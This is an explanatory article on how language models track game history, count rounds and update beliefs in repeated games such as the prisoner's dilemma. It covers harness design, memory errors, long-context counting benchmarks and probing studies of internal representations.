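# How language models track history and stay consistent in long repeated games

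## How a language model plays a repeated game

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play a game if someone describes the rules in words and asks for a move. In a repeated game, the same players meet for many rounds, and a sensible move usually depends on what happened earlier. Economists and biologists have long used repeated games to study cooperation among people and animals. Researchers have recently had language models play the same games to find out whether they cooperate, retaliate or forgive. They can learn little from the results unless the model has read the record of past rounds correctly.

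### The prisoner's dilemma and its endings

Most of these studies use the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment between two actions, cooperate and defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore pays more whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Yet two players who both reason this way end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3. (Taking turns at exploiting each other would not help them either, since it averages only 2.5 points a round.)

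Repeating a game changes how players reason, because they can respond to a defection in later rounds. How much it changes their reasoning depends on what they know about the end of the game.

Suppose both players know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so a selfish player defects there. If both expect that, cooperating in round nine gains them nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. Game theorists call this backward induction. Language models seldom follow it all the way. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) told five models that their game would last ten rounds and let them play one another. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round, and GPT-5 defected only in the last. Newer models differ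 more. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Affonso ran only one trial per condition for the frontier models, so these percentages are rough. To save its defection for round ten, a model has to know which round it is in, either from the record of earlier rounds or from a line in the prompt that gives the round number.

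When a game ends at random, the players don't know in advance which round will be the last. If the game continues with probability δ after each round, its expected length is 1/(1 − δ) rounds, or 100 rounds when δ is 0.99. Against an opponent that cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects, cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − δ) points on average. Defecting from the start earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round, for an average total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting when δ is 1/2 or more.

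Finally, the players may not know how long the game will last. For example, the prompt might say "several rounds" or give only a minimum. When Pal and colleagues changed "10 rounds" to "at least 10 rounds", all five models cooperated in every round of every game.

### Strategies

A strategy is a complete rule for playing the repeated game. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines it as a map from the history, the record of the rounds so far, to a probability of cooperating in the next one. Four strategies come up constantly:

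- Always defect ignores the history.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.
- Generous tit-for-tat does the same but lets some defections pass, cooperating after a defection with a small probability q.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects for the rest of the game.

Many strategies depend only on the previous round. A memory-one strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperation, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In the table, C stands for cooperate and D for defect. The player's own move comes first, so CD means the player cooperated and the other defected.

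| Strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Grim trigger, memory-one version | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row describes a memory-one version of grim trigger. The usual form depends on the whole past, since one defection in round 2 still decides the move in round 90. The memory-one version produces the same moves as long as the player never misreads or mistypes, because after the trigger the player itself always defected in the previous round. But suppose that, after the trigger, the player cooperates by mistake in round 50 and the other player cooperates too. The previous outcome is now CC, so the memory-one version goes back to cooperating, while the usual form keeps defecting. Pal and colleagues found exactly the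 memory-one version in GPT-4o when they asked it 50 times for a move in each of the five situations.

### The harness

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) describes such models as "inherently stateless". The model has access to the history of a game only through the text of the prompt. A chat application seems to remember earlier messages because its software sends them to the model again.

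In an experiment, a program called the harness runs the game, writes the prompt each round and reads off the model's move. The harness also determines how much of the past the model sees. Some harnesses include every round, while others include only a history window, a fixed number of the most recent rounds. The model's memory of the game is therefore the history in the prompt, which it reads from scratch each time it moves.

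Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) provide the standard example in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*. In each round, their program gave each of the two players its own prompt, made up of the rules, the history so far and a question asking for the next choice. Each player answered with a single token, which is a word or fragment of a word. The program then added both moves and both scores to the history and repeated the process for ten rounds. The options had the neutral names F and J so that words like "defect" would not influence the choice.

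With this set-up, Akata and colleagues ran 1,224 games among GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also used scripted opponents, which follow a fixed program. One of these defected in the first round and cooperated in every later round, but GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. They called GPT-4 unforgiving, but pointed out that constant defection is the equilibrium when the number of rounds is known, so strategic calculation could explain its moves as well as a grudge could. When they told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it resumed cooperating in round three.

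The design has lasted. Affonso used the same three-part prompt in 2026, with the full history and a stated length, for 25 models.

### From the record to the move

The following prompt is invented, but real ones look much like it. The game has reached round 8.

```
You are playing a repeated game with another player.
Each round, both of you choose Cooperate or Defect.
If both Cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both Defect, each gets 1 point.
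If only one Defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.
After every round there is a 90% chance of another round.
```

Round 1: you Cooperate, other Cooperate. You 3, other 3.
Round 2: you Cooperate, other Cooperate. You 3, other 3.
Round 3: you Cooperate, other Defect. You 0, other 5.
Round 4: you Defect, other Cooperate. You 5, other 0.
Round 5: you Cooperate, other Cooperate. You 3, other 3.
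Round 6: you Cooperate, other Defect. You 0, other 5.
Round 7: you Defect, other Cooperate. You 5, other 0.

This is round 8. Answer with one word: Cooperate or Defect.
```

Turning this text into a recorded move takes up to six steps. The steps describe what the task demands, and a model doesn't have to carry them out one by one. Tit-for-tat, for example, requires no counting. If a model answers with one word, none of the steps are visible.

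The harness first has to give the model the record of past rounds. It can fail by dropping a round, mixing up the two players, or cutting the history too short for the strategy.

Next, the model has to identify the latest round from the entries and work out what each player did in it. The latest round is round 7, in which the other player cooperated. A model that mistakes round 6 for the latest round, or swaps "you" and "other" in round 7, will conclude that the other player defected.

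Some decisions also require counts. The other player has defected twice in seven rounds, and both players have 19 points. A model that counts every "Defect" in the record, including its own, gets four and mistakes a mostly friendly partner for a mostly hostile one.

The model can use the entries and counts to judge what kind of player its opponent is. The sequence above fits both a program that defects every third round and a cooperative player with occasional lapses. It rules out tit-for-tat, which would have had no reason to defect in round 3. At this step, the model can read the facts correctly and still draw a wrong inference from them.

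The model then chooses a move, which does not always follow from its judgement. Akata and colleagues showed this with the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game in which both players gain by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one. People often settle it by taking turns. When GPT-4 played a scripted opponent that alternated in this way, it kept choosing its own preferred option. Yet when the researchers asked it to predict the opponent's next move, it did so correctly from round five onward. When asked to predict first and then choose, it began to alternate in round six. GPT-4 could evidently extract the pattern from the record, but it did not act on the pattern without the extra question.

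Last, the harness parses the model's reply into a move. A crude parser that looks for the first action word would read "I will not Defect, I choose Cooperate" as a defection. Harnesses differ in how they handle a reply they cannot parse. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) discarded the reply and asked again. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a competition for language-model agents, substituted cooperation in its three-player dilemma.

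The opposite default can badly distort a result. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a harness that recorded empty replies as defections in 1,498 of the 1,920 rows for the model Kimi K2. Across all the models in the study, recorded cooperation appeared to fall to 0.76. Among replies that contained text, it fell only from about 0.95 in the first two rounds to 0.89 in rounds nine and ten, so most of the apparent decline came from the parser. Not every study has this problem. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports a check of 40,000 decisions by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, none of which had needed the default. If a harness does substitute a default move and writes it into the history, both players will respond to it in the next round as if the model had chosen it.

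### Missing information, memory errors and dispositions

Suppose the model in the invented game answers "Defect" and the parser reads it correctly. This would surprise a researcher who expected tit-for-tat, because the other player has just cooperated. At least three things could have led the model to defect.

The model may have lacked information. If the harness had failed to add round 7, the last visible move would be the defection in round 6, and a perfect tit-for-tat player would defect. Experimenters can also limit the visible history on purpose. Pal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Phelps and Russell in which GPT-3.5 saw only the most recent round. No player could tell from a single round that an opponent defects every third round.

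The model may also have had the full record and made a memory error, which is a wrong reading, count or sum of the history, whether or not the model states it. The swapped players and the count of four defections are both memory errors. In such cases the model may be following tit-for-tat correctly but applying it to a history that didn't happen.

The model may also have read the history correctly and defected anyway, as a player following grim trigger would after the defection in round 3. The move then reflects the model's disposition, which is the rule by which a player would respond to a history it had read correctly. Only in this case can a researcher use the move as evidence of how forgiving the model is.

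All three appear as the same word in the data, and they can occur together, but they need different remedies. Repairing the harness fixes only the first, and a model that defects out of disposition will keep defecting however clearly the record is presented. Some researchers therefore test comprehension separately. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) asked their models questions about the rules and the history to check that they understood them.

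### Why long games matter

Most earlier studies of language models in repeated games stopped at ten rounds or fewer, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *The Memory Curse*, so memory errors had little chance to appear. Their own games ran for as many as 500 rounds. Short games remain common, however. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), which tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 among others, used ten rounds.

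A player that sees the full history has 14 past moves to read in round 8 and 198 in round 100. If a model misread each move with a probability of 0.5%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one misreading would be about 7% in round 8 and about 63% in round 100. The error rate is made up, and real errors are unlikely to be independent, but a model that looks flawless over ten rounds could still go wrong over a hundred. Strategies that use only the last move would be less affected by such errors than those that need a count of past moves.

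Short games also make dispositions hard to tell apart. After five defections by the other player, generous tit-for-tat with q = 0.1 still has a 59% chance of having retaliated every time, in which case its moves are identical to those of plain tit-for-tat. After 50 defections, that chance is about 0.5%.

Some behaviour takes time to appear. Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2 play 100-round games against an opponent that always defected. The model took roughly five to ten rounds to settle into steady defection, and many earlier experiments had lasted only that long. When the prompt contained the whole history, its play changed again long after round ten.

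## Recalling moves, counting rounds and adding up points

Fontana and colleagues used comprehension questions with known answers to check whether models had read the history correctly. Asking a model to explain its move is a poor way to check this, because the model may make up a reason after the fact. The study tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, which were current in 2024.

### The comprehension questions

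The questions fell into three groups. The right-hand column shows where a model could find the answer in the final version of the prompt.

| Group | Question | Place of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | What is the lowest or highest payoff in a single round? | Payoff rules |
| Rules | Which actions may a player choose? | Payoff rules |
| Rules | What does a player get for a given pair of moves? | Payoff rules |
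| Time | Which round is it now? | A line giving the current round |
| Time | What did a player do in round *i*? | Entry for round *i* |
| Time | How many points did a player get in round *i*? | Entry for round *i* |
| State | How often has a player chosen a given action? | A line giving the counts |
| State | What is a player's total payoff? | A line giving the totals |

Each model played three games of 100 rounds against an opponent that cooperated or defected at random with equal probability. Because the opponent's moves follow no pattern, a model that forgets one can only guess, and a guess is right only half the time. In every round, the model had to answer every version of every question. In round 60, for example, it had to report what each player had done in each of the 59 earlier rounds, which makes 118 questions about moves alone. A whole game has 9,900 such questions.

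Most accuracies were between 0.8 and 1.0. These are averages over all rounds, so they don't show whether errors became more common as the record grew. They also don't give a separate accuracy for the latest round, which is the only one a tit-for-tat player needs.

Fontana and colleagues reached these scores after revising the prompt several times, using Llama 2 as the test case. An earlier version listed the rounds but left out the running totals of moves and points, which a harness can compute and print. Llama 2 had to work out the totals itself, and it did much worse on both state questions. Once the prompt included the totals, its accuracy was nearly perfect. Adding "Let's think step by step" brought no improvement. The final prompt also worked very well for Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, so the researchers did not revise it for them.

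The high scores on the state questions therefore show that the models could find a printed number. They give little evidence of whether the models could have counted for themselves, and the comparison with and without totals covers only Llama 2.

Printed totals can also mislead. The sample prompt in the paper's appendix comes from round 7 and shows rounds 2 to 6. It gives player A 7 points "in total", but that sum covers only the five rounds shown. A model that used it as the score for the whole game would miss any points player A earned in round 1.

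Each comprehension question replaced the request for a move, so the model answered it in a separate call. A correct answer therefore shows that the model could extract the fact when asked, but not that it used the fact when choosing a move. GPT-4's play in the Battle of the Sexes shows that a model can answer correctly without acting on the answer.

### Why a sum is harder than a look-up

A model needs only one entry from the game record to say what the other player did in round 12. If the harness has labelled the rounds, the model can find that entry by matching "Round 12" in the question with "Round 12" in the record. Without labels, it has to count entries until it reaches the twelfth.

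To count defections, the model has to go through the whole record, keep the two players' moves separate, and avoid skipping a round or counting one twice. A single error makes the count wrong unless another error cancels it.

For a total, the model must also attach the right payoff to each round and carry the sum along. With the usual payoffs, a player's total is

3 × (number of CC rounds) + 0 × (CD) + 5 × (DC) + 1 × (DD),

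with the player's own move first. Suppose that 20 rounds have produced 11 CC, 3 CD, 4 DC and 2 DD. The player has 33 + 0 + 20 + 2 = 55 points and the other player has 33 + 15 + 0 + 2 = 50. Now suppose the model misreads a single CC round as CD. It gets 52 points for itself and 52 for the other player, and a five-point lead has become a tie. A model that defects only when it is behind or level would now defect.

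The form of the reply also matters. A model can note a subtotal every few rounds and build on it if it may write before it answers, but not if it must answer with one word.

How much an error matters depends on the decision. Counting 41 defections by the other player instead of 42 in 99 rounds will seldom change a sensible move, but miscounting the current round by one can.

### Counting down to a known ending

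To work out how many rounds remain, a model must subtract the current round number from the announced length. Suppose a model is playing a ten-round game against tit-for-tat and plans to cooperate until the last round, then defect.

| Model's count | What it does | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Cooperates in rounds 1–9, defects in round 10 | 32 |
| One too high | Cooperates in rounds 1–8, defects in rounds 9 and 10 | 30 |
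| One too low | Cooperates in all ten rounds | 30 |

A model's count can easily end up one too low. In round 10 of a ten-round game, the record holds nine finished rounds, and a model that takes the last label for the current round will count it as round 9. If its strategy is to defect only in round 10, it cooperates and the game ends before it defects. The count might also end up one too high if the current round is labeled "round 9" and the model reads it as already finished and adds one.

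Both counting errors look like deliberate strategies in the data. The model that counts too high appears to have carried backward induction one step further than most, and the one that counts too low appears to cooperate unconditionally, even though all three rows come from the same plan.

Whether a model can make this mistake depends largely on the harness. Liu and colleagues stated the round number in every prompt, though their games had no fixed end and continued with a probability of 99%. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used a prompt that labels the past rounds but refers to the current one only as "the next round", so the model has to add one to the last label. That prompt doesn't give the game's length either, so a slip would do little harm. If it did, the same wording would make the error in the table more likely.

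A model cannot count down to the end of a game if it is told the current round but not the total number of rounds. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* compared the models' cooperation with what backward induction predicts for a game with a known end. A later version corrected this. Every game had lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt had given the current round without saying when the game would end. The models' steady cooperation therefore did not depart from the theory.

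### The ten-round games of Pal and colleagues

Only GPT-5 defected in round ten when Pal and colleagues announced the length of the game. Could the other four models have lost count?

The supplement to the paper makes that unlikely. The prompt opened with the rules, including the line "The interaction lasts 10 rounds." It then listed every past round by number, with the moves and payoffs, and ended with "This is Round 10" and the request for a choice. The models didn't have to count rounds, only to connect the 10 in the rules with the 10 at the end of the prompt. In their conclusion, Pal and colleagues describe the models as "informed that the current round is the final one", which is true in substance, although they never called round 10 the last or final round in the prompt.

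That leaves several explanations for the cooperation in round ten. The model may have a cooperative disposition, and so recognised the last round and cooperated anyway. It may have known which round it was in but not used that fact, and continued a pattern that had gone well nine times. Or it may never have put the two numbers together, and so did not notice that the game was ending. The models replied with a single letter and no explanation, so we can't tell from their answers which explanation is right.

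In a separate experiment in the supplement, Pal and colleagues described the same dilemma as a single encounter, told the models there would be no further interaction, and asked each one 50 times. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated all 50 times, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated 8 times, and Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated.

A cooperative disposition is enough to explain Llama's cooperation, since it cooperated even in the single encounter, where there was no future to protect. Claude and GPT-4o defected every time in the single encounter, so a general refusal to defect can't explain why they cooperated in round ten. They may have been loyal to a partner who had cooperated nine times, a disposition that a single-round game can't reveal. Otherwise, they overlooked the ending or ignored it. A comprehension question in round ten, such as "How many rounds will follow this one?", would show whether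 they had noticed the ending.

The evidence is also limited in other ways. Each pair of models played only one game, for 15 games in all, and GPT-5 played in five. The researchers chose settings that make the replies nearly deterministic, so 50 identical answers are weaker evidence than 50 independent ones would be. GPT-5 also ran at high reasoning effort, so it could work through the problem before replying with its letter. Still, the ending did affect its play, since it cooperated throughout when the prompt announced "at least 10 rounds".

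### Other evidence on the last round

Smaller models seem to respond to whether a game has a fixed end without tracking how near that end is. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested models of up to 32 billion parameters. The largest cooperated more when the game could continue indefinitely than when it had a fixed end, by 1.8 to 3.3 of the game's tokens, depending on how much randomness the sampling settings allowed. But no model defected specifically in the last round. The models may have learned to associate a fixed end with less cooperation without working out what the current round number implies.

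Some models produce text that identifies the final round. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), a Mixtral model wrote "Since this is the final round and there are no future rounds to consider" in the third round of a three-round game, and then defected. The paper treats this as a sophisticated grasp of backward induction, which goes too far, because defecting in the last round is only the first step of that argument and the model had cooperated, or at least had not unravelled the game, until then. The remark is still better evidence than any move alone that a model had registered its position in the game, though it is a single example from a very short game.

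Among newer models, Gemini 3 Pro shows the clearest sign of keeping count. In Affonso's games, both it and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped cooperating completely in round ten. If either model had often mistaken round ten for round nine, it should still have cooperated sometimes. The words in Gemini 3's written reasoning changed at the same point, from "trust" and "reputation" to "strategic" and "defect". The sample prompt in the article gives the total as ten rounds and labels the past ones, so the models had enough information to work out which round they were in.

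Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 56% and 59% of final rounds, much like Opus 4.6. People in comparable experiments usually cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds. Affonso leans towards explaining the difference by a cooperative disposition, because the Claude models still wrote about fairness and mutual benefit in the last round, but allows that they may not be inclined to apply backward induction to such decisions. A model that had overlooked the ending could also have written about fairness, so these comments don't show that the models knew the game was about to end.

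### Counting in current models

Much of the recent evidence on counting comes from tests unrelated to games. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) uses long texts made up of short entries, such as text messages that are either spam or genuine, each with a date and a user number. Models answer questions about the whole collection, such as how many entries belong to a category, how one user's entries differ from the rest, or whether a category became more common after a certain date. A player in a repeated game may need to answer very similar questions, such as how often the other player has defected and whether the defections have become more frequent.

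Numerical answers were scored as 0.75 raised to the power of the error, so a count off by one scored 0.75 and a count off by five scored about 0.24. Other answers had to match exactly. The table gives average scores out of 100 by length of text.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
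| GPT-5 nano | 71.0 | 47.8 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.5 | 24.7 | 17.3 |

A game history is easier in one way, because the moves are already labelled and the model doesn't have to classify them. But when Bertsch and colleagues printed the correct category beside every entry, the four models they tested gained only 0.8 to 10.9 points. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the relevant entries and combining them, which a player keeping score must also do.

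Models lost some of the points by failing to answer rather than by counting wrong. With 256,000 tokens of text, Gemini 3 Pro used up its output allowance on reasoning in 45% of cases without giving an answer. GPT-5.2 often declared the task impossible. It attempted only 32% of the questions at that length, compared with 83% for GPT-5, but was right somewhat more often than GPT-5 on those it attempted.

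How well these results apply to a repeated game depends on the length of its record. An entry like "Round 7: you Defect, other Cooperate. You 5, other 0." takes about 20 tokens, so a table of 100 rounds takes roughly 2,000 tokens and a table of 500 rounds roughly 10,000. Both tables fall at the short end of the benchmark, where the best models do well but still make mistakes. A full transcript is far longer because it also includes the model's earlier replies. If each reply were 500 words long, the limit Liu and colleagues set for reasoning in their games, 100 rounds would take about 65,000 tokens.

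Scores have risen since but are still below 100%. In *LongHarness Bench*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol Oolong's synthetic questions with about 128,000 tokens of text. It scored 64% when it read the text directly, and between 70% and 86% when software let it search the text or process it in pieces. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), published in October, still lists Oolong as a benchmark that frontier models have not mastered, while RULER, an older test of mostly retrieval tasks, has become too easy for them. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found a similar split in GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which often did well on the easier long-text tasks but got sharply worse as the tasks became harder.

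Models are much better at looking things up. In one task that Pham and colleagues designed, the model gets 320 shuffled records of past computations. It has to find eight of them in sequence, using each result to search for the next, and one wrong record makes the final answer wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94% of these tasks while reading about 120,000 tokens of text directly. If the errors were independent, that would mean more than 99% accuracy per step. On Oolong, with a text of about the same length, the same model lost more than a third of the points.

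A look-up that needs a little counting falls between the two, as in "What did the other player do the third time you defected?" A benchmark called MRCR tests this by placing several similar requests in a long conversation and asking for, say, the second poem on a topic. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on it, while Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, scored 41.3%. The gap matters because experimenters who need thousands of moves have good reason to pick the cheaper model.

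For the strongest models of 2026, misreading a clearly labelled round is an unlikely explanation for a strange move, but a wrong count or total is still plausible when the record is long and the model has to work from the text alone. Tools can remove much of the problem. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 59% on Oolong when it read the full text and 72% when it worked as a coding agent, on a sample that ranged from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. Code is even better suited to a table of rounds, where a few lines can count the defections exactly, but a model that has to answer "Cooperate" or "Defect" immediately can't run any.

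## How past moves are represented inside the model

You can't tell from a model's single-letter answer to a game prompt which past rounds affected it, but researchers who can run the model themselves can look at the numbers it computes on the way to that answer. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Jan Sobotka, Mustafa Karabag and Ufuk Topcu tested how much of the history they could recover from those numbers, and whether the model's move followed from what they recovered.

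### Linear probes

A language model processes its prompt in a series of layers. Each layer gives every token a new list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state. The model computes its next token from the hidden state of the last token, so any part of the game's history that affects a one-letter answer has to be reflected in that hidden state.

A linear probe is a simple formula that turns a hidden state into an estimate. To estimate the probability that the opponent plays action A, for example, the probe computes

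p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)),

where the h's are the numbers in the hidden state, the w's are weights and b is a constant. Researchers choose the weights by training the probe on games for which they know the right answer, without changing the model. They then try it on new games. If the estimates are accurate, the hidden state contains information about the opponent that a weighted sum can extract.

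The model may still not use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, points out that a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. Sobotka and colleagues call the probe's estimate an "internal belief". Below, "belief" means only this estimate, unless the model states the belief in words.

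### The games and the models

Probing requires access to hidden states, which companies don't provide for closed models such as GPT-5. Sobotka and colleagues therefore used three open models from 2024 and 2025: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

The models played three kinds of game. In Generalized Kuhn Poker, three players bet on hidden cards for up to three rounds. In The Chameleon, players give one-word clues to find out which of them doesn't know a secret word. The third, the repeated matrix game, is the only one with a long record of past rounds. Two players choose between A and B, with randomly drawn payoffs. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, whatever the model does, and the model has to infer that probability from the history.

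For the experiments on the opponent's strategy, the researchers simulated up to 30 rounds between two random players, put the full record in the prompt and asked the model for the next move. Even the moves listed as the model's own were random. The results therefore show how a model processes a finished record, but not how its play changes over a game it has played itself.

Of 4,000 such games, 2,600 were used to train the probes, 600 to choose their settings and 800 to test them. In four of five tasks across the three games, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers to the same question. This comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on many solved examples while the models answered without any.

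A probe may also be accurate because it counts the moves itself. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear formula on the raw history instead of Llama's hidden states. The formula estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, so the probe's success on that task doesn't show that Llama had computed how often the opponent played A.

When the prompt instead described two possible types of opponent and Llama had to infer which one it faced, the raw-history formula did no better than chance, while the probe did much better. Llama must therefore have partly combined the history with the descriptions.

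The probes were less accurate when inferring a player's type took more steps. When the prompt gave each type's probability of playing A, the probes for the larger models identified the type in more than 75% of games. When each type had one probability for "blue" rounds and another for "red" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Some errors are unavoidable because a few moves aren't enough to reliably distinguish two similar types.

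### First, latest and middle moves

Researchers trained probes on Llama 3.1 70B's hidden states in round 15 to decode the opponent's move in each earlier round. They recorded how many passes through the training data each probe needed to reach 80% accuracy on games it had not trained on. The first and latest moves were the easiest to decode, with almost perfect accuracy after about 20 passes. Probes for moves in the middle needed the most passes.

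People who memorise a list also tend to remember its beginning and end best. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes the better recall of early items partly to the order in which a model processes text. In its experiments, a network that processed a list strictly in order recalled the first items best and usually started with them. T5, whose encoder takes in the whole list at once, showed no such bias.

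Sobotka and colleagues warn that an opponent could exploit this pattern by cooperating at first, defecting in the middle of the game and cooperating again towards the end. The probe results alone don't show that this would work, because the middle moves were still present in the model, although they took longer to decode. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between whether information is present, whether a linear probe can extract it, and how complex a decoder has to be to do so. Training time is a separate measure of how quickly a probe learns to extract the information.

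Some of the delay could come from how probes learn. A probe trained in small steps learns fastest from features that vary strongly between hidden states. Even in round 15, the opponent's first move was associated with some of the largest differences between Llama's hidden states. The probe may learn to decode that move quickly because it affects the hidden states more, even if the model still retains the other moves.

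The probe also reads only one layer at one position. The full history was in the prompt, and later layers could still retrieve a middle move from its place in the text. Representing the middle moves separately would also have had little benefit for Llama's play, because against an opponent with a fixed probability of playing A, only the number of A moves matters, not their order.

A stronger test would use a game in which a single move in the middle matters. For example, if a model normally follows grim trigger, experimenters could place the opponent's only defection in round 1, 8 or 14 and see whether the model overlooks it more often in round 8.

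### The Bayesian coherence coefficient

A player who is unsure about the opponent should revise their beliefs about the opponent after every move, and Bayes' theorem gives the right size of each revision. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Bayesian coherence coefficient (BCC), which measures how well a model follows the theorem. Sobotka and colleagues applied it to beliefs about the opponent's type.

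One of their prompts describes an opponent who plays A with probability 0.28 if it is of type 1 and 0.63 if it is of type 2. Suppose both types are equally likely at first and the opponent plays A. This move is 0.63/0.28 = 2.25 times as likely from type 2, so the odds on type 2 rise from 1:1 to 2.25:1, a probability of 69%. A second A multiplies the odds by 2.25 again, raising the probability to 84%.

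Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each A should add log 2.25 = 0.81 to the log-odds of type 2, and each B should subtract 0.67. If the decoded belief rises correctly to 69% after the first A but only to 75% after the second, the second update is log(0.75/0.25) − log 2.25 = 0.29, just over a third of the correct 0.81.

In general, let b_t(1) and b_t(2) be the decoded probabilities of the two types after round t. Let a_t be the opponent's move in that round, and π₁(a_t) and π₂(a_t) the probabilities that each type would make it. Then

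observed update = log[b_t(2) / b_t(1)] − log[b_{t−1}(2) / b_{t−1}(1)]

expected update = log[π₂(a_t) / π₁(a_t)]

BCC in round t = correlation between observed and expected updates across all games.

A BCC of 1 means that the updates rise in a straight line with the evidence, and a BCC of 0 means no linear relationship. The BCC doesn't depend on the size of the updates, so it would still be 1 if every update were a third of the right size. The researchers therefore also reported the slope of a line fitted to the updates, which is 1 when the updates are the right size and less than 1 when they are too small.

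In 800 matrix games, the BCC of the decoded beliefs fell by more than half by round 10. Llama's updates were roughly the right size in the early rounds. Later updates still tended to go in the right direction but were too small. In the poker and Chameleon games, the BCC had fallen by half by the third turn.

### Why the updates may look too small

Part of the effect could come from beliefs that are already nearly certain. If the decoded probability of type 2 is 99%, another A should raise it to about 99.6%, which on the log-odds scale is as large a change as going from 50% to 69%. A probe whose estimates level off at 99% would show no update, even if the model had fully registered the move.

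How much this matters depends on how differently the types play. If they play A with probabilities of 0.28 and 0.63, ten typical rounds would make an ideal observer only about 93% confident of the correct type, leaving plenty of room for further updates. With probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, three typical rounds would be enough to pass 99%.

A model might also give older moves less weight. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed small open models 100 flips of a coin whose chance of heads changed from 75% to 25% halfway through. The models' predictions closely matched a version of Bayes' rule in which each flip's influence fades as new flips arrive. Such fading helps a model adapt when an opponent changes strategy, but makes it underuse older evidence when the strategy stays the same.

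Fading would also make some updates too small. Suppose a model's log-odds are 3, a probability of about 95%, and lose a tenth of their value each round. Another A then raises them by 0.81 − 0.30 = 0.51 instead of 0.81, while a B lowers them by 0.67 + 0.30 = 0.97 instead of 0.67. If fading were the cause, late updates would be too small for moves that fit the current belief and too large for moves that contradict it. A ceiling on the probe's estimates would make both kinds of update too small, so measuring them separately would help to tell the explanations apart.

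Models can update too little even without a long game. Imran and colleagues gave base models, which have had no training as assistants, a single piece of evidence at a time, and all of them did this. The models they list, which had up to about 15 billion parameters, had slopes between 0.30 and 0.48.

Some models update too much. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models 100 flips of a biased coin, which behaves much like an opponent with a fixed strategy. The smaller models' predictions stayed too close to 50%, but the larger models' predictions often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. The finding that updates become too small therefore can't be generalized to every model and task.

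Updates that are too small late in the game also do little harm against an opponent that never changes, because a player who has correctly identified the opponent's type already knows enough to choose well. They would do much more harm if the opponent started defecting in round 50, but none of these matrix games tested that.

### From belief to move

The best response to a belief is the action with the highest expected payoff if that belief is true. In 1,000 matrix games, Sobotka and colleagues found that best-responding to the decoded belief would have earned more on average than choosing A and B with the model's own probabilities.

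A model can score below the best response even when it prefers the better action. Suppose action A earns 8 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while action B always earns 5. If the opponent plays A 60% of the time, A averages 5.6 points. A model that plays A with 80% probability and B otherwise averages 5.48, which is 0.12 points less than it would get by always playing A.

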